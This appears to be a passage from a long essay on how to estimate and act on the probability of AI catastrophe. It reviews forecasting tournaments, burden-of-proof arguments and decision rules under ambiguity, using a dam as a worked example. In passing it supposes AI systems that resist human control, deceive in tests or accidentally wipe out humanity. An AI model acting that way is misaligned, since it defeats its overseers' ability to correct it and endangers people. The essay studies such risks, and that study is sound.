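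Giving "yes" and "no" equal probability is reasonable when a question uses nonsense words. "Greeblic" could as easily mean one thing as its opposite, so we have no more reason to expect a yes than a no. But we know what extinction is, and the rule stops working once the words mean something. Keynes used the name "principle of indifference" for the idea that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. He showed how it can fail with the example of a book of unknown colour. If we give "the book is red" a probability of 50% because we know nothing about its colour, we must also give 50% each to "the book is black" and "the book is blue". The probabilities then add up to 150%, even though only one of the three statements can be true.

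The rule has the same problem with the starship. If the possibilities are that the aliens kill everyone or that they don't, it gives a 50% chance that they kill everyone. If the possibilities are that they kill everyone, some people or nobody, it gives 33%. If killing everyone is split into doing so on purpose and doing so by accident, and survival stays a single possibility, it gives 67%. Alexander's own objection to counting scenarios applies here, because these possibilities may not be equally likely.

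Treating the chance as an unknown parameter doesn't help. If all anyone knows about a yearly risk is that it lies between one in a billion and one in ten, there are at least three natural ways to spread belief evenly over that range.

| Equally plausible at the start | Probability of catastrophe next year |
|---|---|
| Every yearly rate | 5% |
| Every power of ten | 0.5% |
| Every average waiting time, from 10 to a billion years | 2 in 100 million |

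The average waiting time is one divided by the yearly rate, so all three rows describe the same range. The first answer is nearly three million times the last only because of the choice of scale.

Ignorance therefore doesn't justify an estimate of 50%, and a person who gives that number needs a reason as much as one who gives 1%. Ignorance doesn't justify a negligible number either, so this argument doesn't support Cowen. It also doesn't undermine Alexander's 33%, which he reached by thinking about AI for a long time, not by applying his rule.

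### Cowen asks for a model

Cowen replied to Alexander, who replied in turn, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*. In April 2023 Cowen made a different complaint, that he could find no refereed paper that met his standard and used a formal model to show that the risk from advanced AI is high (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He had asked GPT-4 and a number of people who ought to know. If the chance of catastrophe were even 30%, he argued, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He asked young readers what they would infer from such a gap in any other field, but added that the gap does not make the claims wrong.

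How far the absence of such a paper should lower the estimate depends on how much more likely the paper would be if the danger were real. Suppose the chance that one would have been published by then is 60% if the danger is real and 40% if it is a false alarm, since people publish models of false alarms too. The chance of no paper is then 40% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't, so the absence multiplies the odds of danger by 0.4/0.6, and someone at 30% should move to about 22%. Someone should go from 30% to almost nothing only if they are nearly certain that a real danger would have produced the paper.

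Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that people worried about AI had not tried hard enough to write formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would add much. In his own paper, he had wanted to establish it as a credible hypothesis that AI systems might seek power against human wishes. He thought most people who found this credible would want to investigate it, whether they put the probability at 10% or 90%.

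Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) repeats the demand for a more convincing case and adds a political objection, that people worried about AI are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a danger that is far from certain. This is a better argument than the one Alexander attacked. It assumes only that a government should be able to justify what it imposes on people, not that the risk is small.

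### No reference class and no theory

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) developed that objection in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that the existing estimates have too weak a basis to justify public policy, especially policy that restricts what people may do. They largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and they do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

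Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers in the same city, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses. Forecasters of world events have to use cases that are less alike. In 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from treaties. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

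The second way is to use a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory connects the present state of AI with its future. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the brain. That assumption is much less well supported than the physics of an impact, and the estimates don't address whether people could control such a system.

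The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, where a forecaster says that the number comes from experience and intuition and asks others to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their test is whether a minister could explain the estimate to the people who would be worse off if the government acted on it, such as the companies and researchers who would lose access to openly released AI models.

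This argument is about what can justify coercion, and it is weaker as an argument about what to believe. If the estimates have no good basis, a government has no reason to believe either 10% or 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor do seem to believe something like 0.01%. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

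### A tournament that changed few minds

Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events, spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

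| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The highest quarter of the experts' estimates were at least a hundred times as high as the lowest quarter of the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, because trained forecasters have done better than specialists in past research, but they don't think either group had much evidence to work from. The participants' written reasons contain few quantitative models. Participants suggested that an AI system might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

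Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. This is what we would expect if participants had different priors and the tournament's arguments were weak evidence.

The estimates vary widely, but the quartiles set a minimum for each group's mean. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more and another quarter between 0.38% and 1%, so their mean was at least 0.34%. The experts' mean was likewise at least 3.8%. Even the lower figure, applied to eight billion people, amounts to about 27 million expected deaths. A government that trusted either group would have plenty of reason to act, so the disagreement between them matters less than it appears. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but Narayanan and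 Kapoor can reply that both groups may share a bias, which averaging would leave in place. Many forecasters come from circles that already worry about AI, and a high P(doom) can be a way to show commitment to the cause.

They also distrust how the tournament rewarded participants. Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what others would say. This method has worked for questions such as the effects of Covid policies, where more effort leads people towards the truth. But if there is little evidence to find, the easiest strategy in a future tournament would be to copy the published medians, and the answers might then move closer together even though nobody had learned anything.

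### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that when forecasters can't explain their estimates of rare events, we can't use their past results to decide whom to trust either.

Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer separate sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. How many questions must each answer before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score?

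The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. G's floor, ε, is 1%. The two forecasters differ only on the share ε of questions whose true probability is below the floor. On those questions, F's expected advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, it is about ε² (one in 10,000) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (one in a million) under the Brier score.

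Luck is a much bigger influence on any single score. It averages out only slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so an advantage of one in 10,000 becomes visible after roughly 10,000² questions:

logarithmic score: 1/ε⁴ = 100 million questions

Brier score: 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion questions

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overstating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

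That is too strong. Most of the luck in their example arises because F and G answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, and luck cancels out there. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either score, and only about a thousand of those concern events with a probability below 1%. Someone who only wants to know whether G's 1% is too high needs even fewer questions and can collect 300 unrelated possible disasters to which G gave 1%. If that figure were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. The same arithmetic applied to 300 years of reactor operation without a core melt.

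The main obstacle is that nobody has 300 questions that resemble extinction by AI. A forecaster might predict floods, coups and bank failures very well and still be hopeless at predicting this. Narayanan and Kapoor make that point separately, using the example of a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and then announces that aliens will land within a year. The argument depends mostly on this point, and the calculation adds little.

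They suspect that the scores also encourage high answers. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a wide range might report the upper end to be safe. They say more exactly in a footnote that the forecaster does best by reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the true chance is either 0.1% or 10%, with equal confidence in each, should report about 5%, even though the middle of that range in powers of ten is 1%. But 5% is also the right number to use in a single decision about protection, for the same reason as with the new dam, so the score is not rewarding exaggeration here.

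### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but they deliberately leave these aside. People cite high estimates to argue for restricting freedom, so the burden of evidence falls on those estimates. A low estimate used to argue for a restriction would deserve the same scrutiny.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, through policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. They would limit forecasting to nearer milestones, such as the effect of AI on particular jobs, where forecasters can build up a track record. Even those forecasts need careful wording. One forecasting site gave a 96% chance that machines would match humans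 by 2040, but it defined a match by performance in graduate exams, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is weak evidence of anything else.

A reader commenting under the essay replies that this uncertainty also weakens its case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader asks, how can anyone know that restrictions would increase it? And if a good policy must help when the risk is negligible, shouldn't it also help when the risk is high?

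The first half of this reply is only partly right. One can know that ice makes a road more dangerous without knowing how many people crash on it, so a claim about whether a policy raises or lowers a risk may be easier to defend than an estimate of the risk, but it still needs its own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor offered more of an argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They therefore prefer resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage from many kinds of failure, to keeping the technology in a few hands. Their policy then depends on a prediction about AI that readers can dispute, not just on the claim that nobody can predict.

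The second half is stronger, and the town below the dam shows why. Suppose new sirens would cost £0.1 million, save £0.15 million in ordinary floods and cut the losses from a dam collapse by a fifth. Strengthening the dam still costs £2 million and prevents a £100 million loss.

| | Benefit minus cost if the risk is negligible | Benefit minus cost if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sirens | £0.05 million | £2.05 million |
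| Strengthening | −£2 million | £8 million |

The sirens would help even if the risk were negligible, and the town should buy them. Strengthening would not, although at a 10% risk it is worth about four times as much. A rule that accepts only policies like the sirens rejects any policy that isn't worthwhile on the lowest estimate, even if it is worthwhile on all the others. Such a rule isn't neutral between the estimates, though it may be right for some restrictions on liberty.

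Another reader raised a difficulty about what the probability assumes. For an asteroid, the sensible figure is the chance of a disaster if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such starting point, because there is no danger unless people build the systems. The companies that build them also already try to make them controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that the probability of extinction is useless for policy. That may well be true of a single probability, but a government choosing between two policies needs the probability under each, and it can compare those without deciding what the world would look like with no precautions. Cowen's reply about the aeroplane calls for the same comparison.

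### When every theory fits the present

A more radical argument than the one from missing data is that the chance of catastrophe from AI is not "canonical", and that more of the same kind of evidence will not make it so. A probability is canonical if reasonable people who start from different scientific theories must end up near the same figure once they have seen the evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because each new observation of its orbit narrows everyone's estimate in the same way.

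The reason is that, under Bayes' theorem, evidence should change people's beliefs only if one theory makes it more likely than another. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure of a theory on which advanced AI turns against people, and an optimist gives that theory 10%. If it and the theory on which institutions keep AI safe predict everything we have seen so far equally well, neither person should change their probability. Another year of progress without a disaster shouldn't change it either, if both theories predicted that equally well.

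Some news may even widen the disagreement between the pessimist and the optimist. When an AI system finds thousands of security flaws in software, the pessimist sees a dangerous ability and the optimist sees a better tool for defenders. They also disagree about which theory is simpler, and therefore about which should start with the higher probability. Also, if "doom" includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history could confirm that the loss was permanent. Extinction would be easier to recognise, but no humans would be left to do so.

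One answer is to imagine a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see an object the size of the Moon coming straight at them. They have no past cases to go on, but they know enough physics to be very worried. On this view, we likewise know a great deal about algorithms, economies and governments, and people on both sides of the AI debate appeal to that knowledge all the time. Defenders of the radical argument respond that the planet's inhabitants agree about gravity, whereas the two sides of the AI debate disagree about the mechanism itself, so more knowledge helps only if it favours one mechanism over the other.

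The radical argument is valid if the rival theories make the same predictions about everything short of the catastrophe, but that is a lot to assume. A theory on which capable systems resist control should lead us to expect more deception in tests than a theory on which they don't. Even small differences add up. Ten independent observations, each just 1.2 times as likely on the pessimist's theory as on the optimist's, would multiply the odds of the pessimist's theory by about six and raise the optimist's probability for it from 10% to 41%. Ten that favored the optimist's theory by the same ratio would lower the pessimist's probability from 90% to 59%.

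The argument does show that people can watch the same events for years and learn much less than they expect. The proposed remedy is good. The two sides should name something that both expect to see before a catastrophe and agree in advance how much it would raise or lower the probability. For example, a laboratory test is more useful if the pessimist and the optimist have both said beforehand what each result would mean.

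Even if they never agree, each of them still has to act. A person can act on a probability that others have no obligation to share, but it gives that person little right to insist that everyone else bear the burden.

### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study the future of technology, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the burden of proof is on those who would dismiss a risk. He starts from the rule in risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow and deal with the harms of AI today. Price thinks we should discuss the future danger and deal with present harms. He objects that the journal dismissed the danger without having anything like the expertise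 needed to rule it out.

He takes an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. A criminal court errs the other way, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In each case, the side whose error would be worse has to prove its case. Wrongly dismissing a danger to all of humanity would be about as bad as a mistake can be, so those who want to set it aside need very strong evidence.

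Price suggests one in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from an AI that could end the species. This is roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, based on about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year. The limit is hard to apply because AI has no natural unit comparable to a flight, and one in 10 million per model, per year and per century are very different standards. Hardly any argument could show that the risk meets such a standard, since even a small chance of a flaw in the argument can outweigh a risk that low.

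Price considers the objection that an engineer can point to objective probabilities and an AI researcher cannot, and replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large trials of its seals in freezing weather, and officials who manage risks often have to work with rough and disputed judgements. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is also a choice that depends on a guess. He accepts that a low bar for taking risks seriously could expose us to Pascal's mugging if the claimed probabilities were tiny, but in the case of AI they are not.

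Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Price therefore defends an unequal burden of proof, but in the opposite direction. Price's examples suggest how both positions can be right. Taking a warning seriously is like admitting a patient for tests, which requires little evidence because a false alarm does little harm. Banning a technology is more like convicting a defendant, which requires much stronger evidence.

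### What a low bar applies to

The two can be put on one scale. Let C be the cost of some precaution, L the loss in a catastrophe and r the share of the risk that the precaution removes. For someone who minimises expected cost, the precaution is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above

C / (L × r)

For strengthening the dam, this gives the 2% from before. A larger L lowers the threshold, as Price says, but a larger C or a less effective precaution raises it. Each measure has its own threshold, so there is no single probability at which a danger becomes "serious".

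Suppose a research programme costs a ten-thousandth as much as the catastrophe would and removes a tenth of the risk. It is worth funding if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A long halt to development might cost a tenth as much as the catastrophe, counting the benefits people would forgo, and remove half the risk. It would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 20%. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should therefore support the research and oppose the halt. The superforecasters' mean of at least 0.34% is also enough to justify the research, as is every figure from 1% to 33% that Alexander thought Cowen might have meant by a distant possibility. Only the figures above 20% would justify the halt.

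"Nobody knows" is a poor reason to refuse a cheap precaution, because being confident that the probability is below 0.1% takes a lot of knowledge. It is a better reason to hesitate over an expensive one, and to spend something on finding out more first if there is time, but hesitating isn't necessarily safe. A person whose honest range is 5–50% can decide in favour of the research programme, since every value in the range is above 0.1%. Only some of those values would justify the halt, and a person with no view about which are more plausible can't use an average to decide.

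## Decision rules for unknown probabilities

Economists and philosophers have proposed several decision rules for people who can't average over their range of probabilities. Many of these rules grew out of a puzzle about an urn.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. You then choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow.

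Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), reported that people very often bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. No set of probabilities fits this pattern. Betting on red rather than black implies that

P(red) > P(black)

while the other choice implies that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first choice. The pattern also violates Savage's "sure-thing principle", under which a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes where both pay the same. In each choice, yellow pays the same whichever bet you take.

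People who choose this way take the bets whose chances they know, one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow. Many would still bet on red if there were one fewer red ball, so they aren't just breaking a tie.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal and came mostly from hypothetical questions. When he asked people to reconsider their answers in light of Savage's principle, some changed them, but a number of thoughtful people, including Savage himself, did not. *Decision under Uncertainty*, Hill's 2018 survey of the field, reports that later experiments confirmed the basic pattern. But when an urn may contain ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer the urn whose contents they don't know.

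Ellsberg's explanation was that people consider the quality of their information as well as how likely and desirable each result is. He called poor or conflicting information "ambiguity". Someone with such information may find that a best guess changes "almost hourly with his mood", while the worst reasonable estimate seems much more solid. Leike made the same complaint about his P(doom) 62 years later.

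### Several rules for one dam

Suppose the engineers' best guess is that the new dam has a 1% chance of collapsing this winter, but they think the chance could reasonably be anything from 0.1% to 20%. Strengthening the dam still costs £2 million and prevents a loss of £100 million. If the town relies on the best guess, its expected loss from leaving the dam alone is £1 million, so it should not pay to strengthen it.

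The best-known alternative is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), put on a formal footing. A person who follows it takes a whole set C of probabilities seriously and gives an option f the value

V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], over all p in C

where u measures how good each result is. The person works out the expected utility of the option under every probability in the set, keeps the lowest, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The town's worst expected loss is £20 million if it leaves the dam alone and £2 million if it strengthens it, so it should strengthen it. It should do so whenever the top of the range is above 2%, whatever the best guess.

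Maxmin also fits the choices from the urn. The urn may contain no black balls, so the worst expectation for a bet on black is $0, compared with $33 for red. It may also contain no yellow balls, so the worst expectation for "red or yellow" is $33, compared with $67 for "black or yellow".

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if they were using maxmin with some set of probabilities. One condition is that hedging between two equally attractive bets never makes things worse. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture, and you are indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if you draw red and one that pays $100 if you draw black. Under this condition, you would be at least as happy with half of each bet, which pays $50 whichever color you draw.

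Maxmin can be extremely cautious. If you know nothing about an urn of black and white balls, and your set for black therefore runs from 0% to 100%, you should prefer to bet on an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones. A common way to soften the rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951, is to give the worst case a weight w and the best case the rest:

V(f) = w × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − w) × (highest expected utility)

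If the town leaves the dam alone, its weighted loss in millions of pounds is 20w + 0.1(1 − w). This exceeds the £2 million cost of protection when w is above 1.9/19.9, or about 9.5%.

Ellsberg's own rule combines the worst case with the best guess instead of the best case. With weight w on the worst case, the loss is 20w + (1 − w), and the town should protect the dam if w is above 1/19, or 5.3%. Such a small weight is enough to reverse the decision based on the best guess because the top of the range is ten times the probability at which protection becomes worthwhile.

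Ellsberg anticipated the objection that this double-counts the worst possibilities. The best guess should already give each of them the weight it deserves, so adding more distorts the estimate. His cautious person replies that he knows how little the best guess is based on. He would rely on it "if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are high he also wants to know how much he might reasonably expect to lose. This reply is convincing if the best guess is a rough number that someone produced under pressure. It is weaker if the best guess is an average over everything the person believes, because it is hard to say what the extra weight represents.

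### Making large expected losses count for more

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 for people who do have a second-order distribution but still dislike ambiguity. The town works out its expected loss for each possible value of the chance parameter t. It then applies a curved function φ to each of these expected losses before averaging:

V(f) = average of φ(E_p[u(f)]), weighted by the plausibility of each p

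If φ is a straight line, only the mean of t matters, as it does for anyone who minimises expected cost. A suitably curved φ gives large expected losses more than proportional weight.

For example, suppose the engineers think it 95.5% likely that t is 0.1% and 4.5% likely that it is 20%, which averages about 1%. If φ squares each expected loss in £ million, the average of the squares is about 18.0, and its square root is about 4.2. By this measure, leaving the dam alone is as bad as a certain loss of £4.2 million, so the town should protect it. If t were equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the mean would still be 1%, but the equivalent loss would be only £1.1 million, and the town should not protect the dam. This sensitivity to the whole distribution is an advantage over maxmin, which depends only on the worst end of the range.

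Economists call this the smooth ambiguity model, and it has become popular partly because it separates beliefs from attitudes to uncertainty. The engineers can supply the distribution, and the town council can decide how strongly to curve φ. Maxmin makes this division difficult. If the council uses a range of 0.1–5% instead of 0.1–20%, an outsider can't tell whether it knows more about the dam or minds uncertainty less.

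Hill discusses the criticism that the smooth model's curve, φ, is supposed to describe someone's tastes, while poor evidence is a feature of their beliefs. A council with a sharply curved φ would treat a well-studied dam and a barely studied one alike if the engineers gave the same distribution for both. The model also doesn't help engineers who can't give a distribution.

### Wider ranges for higher stakes

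Ellsberg's remark about pennies suggests that a person might reasonably rely on a rough guess for a small decision but not for a large one. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, develops this into a rule. A person has several sets of probabilities, one inside another, instead of a single set. The larger the set, the more confident the person is in whatever holds throughout it. Hill compares this to a scientific community in which the leading researchers agree on a precise figure, the full professors agree only on a range, and everyone in the field agrees only on a wider range.

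The person chooses the set according to what is at stake:

V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], over all p in D(f)

where D(f) is the set that matches the importance of the decision. Hill's approach also works with rules other than maxmin.

Suppose the engineers are fairly confident that t is between 0.5% and 1.5%, but very confident only that it is between 0.1% and 20%. The town should use the wider range for its £100 million decision, and so should strengthen the dam. Suppose also that a sailing club has a £10,000 boathouse below the dam and could move it uphill for £200. The ratio of cost to loss is the same as the town's, but the club's stakes are small enough for it to use the narrower range. Its worst expected loss is then £150, which is less than the £200 cost of moving, so it should leave the boathouse where it is.

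Under the usual theory, two people with the same beliefs and the same ratio of cost to loss should make the same choice. Hill's rule allows them to differ, which seems sensible for a sailing club and a town. It also separates beliefs from values, since the nested sets describe what the engineers believe and D describes how much confidence the council wants before acting on those beliefs. But someone still has to choose D, and there is no obvious line between small and large stakes.

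Some scientific reports already state the confidence levels that such a rule needs. Hill's talk *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025) began with UN climate scientists' estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Their best estimate is 3°C. They have high confidence that the warming is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. A planner who needed high confidence for a decision could not rely on the 5°C limit.

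Kyburg and two colleagues proposed a related idea in the 1980s, in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*. They start with the wide interval that is least likely to be wrong, and move to narrower ones only if it doesn't settle the decision. In their example, someone who has eaten four good wild berries finds another of the same kind. At 99% confidence, the chance that this one is good lies between 35% and 100%, which is too wide to settle whether to eat it. At 75% confidence, the chance lies between 75% and 100%, and the person should eat the berry.

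They also limit how far the interval may be narrowed. If a bet pays 20 to 1, they see no point in relying on assumptions with a 5% chance of being wrong. For the dam, where the loss is fifty times the cost, this would exclude any assumption with more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. If the interval is still too wide at that limit, they accept that the analysis gives no answer.

### No answer, or a good enough one

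Other theorists also leave some choices undecided. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. The town does better to leave the dam alone at 0.1% and to strengthen it at 20%, so this unanimity rule doesn't rank the two options.

Few people dispute the rankings the unanimity rule gives, but many want a way to choose when it gives none. In those cases, the town could keep the status quo, postpone the decision, toss a coin or use maxmin. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010), by Gilboa, Schmeidler and two other economists, combines unanimity and maxmin in this way. They call a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expectation is at least as high as the alternative's.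 By these definitions, strengthening the dam is subjectively but not objectively rational. A council could honestly say that it had good reasons for its decision, but not that its critics were mistaken.

Robust satisficing, an approach associated with the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, looks for an option that is good enough under the widest range of conditions, rather than the best option. The town first decides the largest expected loss it could accept, say £3 million. Leaving the dam alone meets that standard only if t is at most 3%, but strengthening it does so for every value of t, so the town should strengthen it.

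The result depends on the standard. If the town could accept a cost of at most £1.5 million, strengthening the dam for £2 million would always be too expensive. Leaving the dam alone would be acceptable up to a t of 1.5%, so the town should do nothing. A poorer town may therefore have to take the risk, which is plausible if it doesn't have the £2 million. But a council could also pick whichever standard leads to the decision it already wanted, so it is better to set the standard before comparing the options.

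### Two bets and a certain profit

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that a perfectly rational person would not need any of these rules. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, considers someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is the whole range from 10% to 80%. She knows that she will have two offers, one straight after the other, and that she will learn nothing about the weather in between:

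| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

A person who has a single probability and cares only about money would accept Bet A if that probability was below 60% and Bet B if it was above 40%, so she would always accept at least one. For the person with the wide range, each bet is better than refusing under some probabilities in her set and worse under others, so on many theories of imprecise credence she may refuse both. She would then miss the guaranteed $5 profit from accepting both.

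She could avoid this by treating the midpoint of her range, 45%, as her probability whenever she bets. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga objects that if her evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

Another possibility is that refusing Bet A commits her to accepting Bet B. Elga replies that refusing Bet A changed neither the weather nor what Bet B pays. Someone who cares only about money therefore has the same reasons for and against Bet B as if nobody had offered her Bet A. Philosophers who defend sticking to plans answer that this leaves people with more money. Elga mentions this view but doesn't try to refute it fully.

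Elga (2012) later withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepting that someone who uses maxmin and looks ahead would not refuse both bets. If she has accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B too guarantees her $5, whereas refusing it leaves her with a worst expectation of −$5. If she has refused Bet A, Bet B has a worst expectation of −$7.50, so she will refuse it too. Because she can foresee this at the start, she is effectively choosing between $5 and nothing, so she accepts both bets.

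Others deny that the argument works even against more permissive rules. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality demands over a series of choices. They also argue that people with imprecise credences can choose sensibly without those assumptions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply to Elga, adds that theories that use a single probability have serious trouble representing agnosticism.

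Even if Elga is wrong about rationality, his example shows why it can be a mistake to make decisions one at a time. Suppose a planner doesn't know whether a region will become wetter or drier. She might reject flood defences because they would be wasted in a drier climate, and then reject a reservoir because it would be wasted in a wetter one. If building both would pay for itself in either climate, she should consider them together.

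### Paying not to know

In the correction, Elga also notes that a person who follows maxmin may have to pay to avoid relevant information. Ellsberg's urn provides an example.

Suppose a follower of maxmin must choose between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. She prefers black or yellow, which has a known expectation of $67. But before she chooses, someone tells her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black. There may be no black balls, while a ball that isn't yellow has at least a one in three chance of being red, so she will choose red and abandon her original plan.

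If she can foresee this, she knows that hearing the answer means ending up with "red or yellow", whose worst expectation is only $33, so she should pay up to $33 not to hear it. Free information can't reduce the expected value of a decision for someone with a single probability, because they can always ignore it, but a follower of maxmin can't count on herself to do that.

She could solve the problem by deciding in advance and keeping to her decision, if she is able to. According to Hill, some defenders of such rules accept that the rules give awkward results over time, but think this is worth tolerating in order to take the quality of evidence into account.

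More practically, maxmin would lead the town to undervalue research. Suppose the engineers offer a survey that would reveal t exactly. If t is 20%, the survey shows that the dam is dangerous and the town spends £2 million on strengthening it, as it would have without the survey. The survey doesn't improve the worst case, so a town that follows maxmin should pay nothing for it. But t is probably much lower, in which case the survey would save the town £2 million. A rule that gives some weight to the best case or the best guess avoids this mistake.

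### When the precaution is also dangerous

So far strengthening the dam has been safe. Suppose instead that the work might disturb the foundations, and that the chance of this causing a £100 million collapse could be anything from 0 to 25%. The town's expected losses, in millions of pounds, are then:

| | Leave it alone | Strengthen, if the work is safe | Strengthen, if the work may be dangerous |
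|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst case | 20 | 2 | 27 |
| Half weight on each | 10.05 | 2 | 14.5 |

Maxmin now favours leaving the dam alone. So does the weighted rule, whatever weight it gives the worst case, because strengthening has the higher loss at both ends of the range. If the top of the range for the dangerous work were 15% instead of 25%, its worst case would be £17 million and maxmin would favour strengthening again. The decision depends on whether the top of that range is above or below 18%, and the engineers may have no good basis for saying which.

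Ambiguity aversion therefore differs from caution about catastrophes. Ellsberg noticed that his rule would often favour familiar policies over new ones, perhaps even when the familiar policy carries a high risk, because the effects of a new policy are usually less certain. A government that dislikes ambiguity might therefore reject an untested technology or an untested regulation. People who think AI is dangerous and people who think restrictions on AI are dangerous can both use maxmin, with each side giving the other's policy the wider range of probabilities.

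The same difficulty becomes much worse for someone who tries to count all the effects of an action into the distant future, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves described in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping a stranger across the road may change who meets whom and so which people are born, but there is no reason to expect the result to be better rather than worse, so the possibilities cancel out. Paying for bed nets is a harder case. It saves children from malaria, but it also affects the size of future populations, which in turn affects economies, politics and the environment. There are specific reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others to be bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

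Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) applies imprecise credences and a version of the unanimity rule to such cases. If our probability ranges for the long-term effects are wide enough, no charity does better than another under every probability in those ranges. We then can't conclude that giving to a malaria charity is better overall than giving to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The town has the same problem when both of its options may be dangerous, but here the problem arises with almost every choice.

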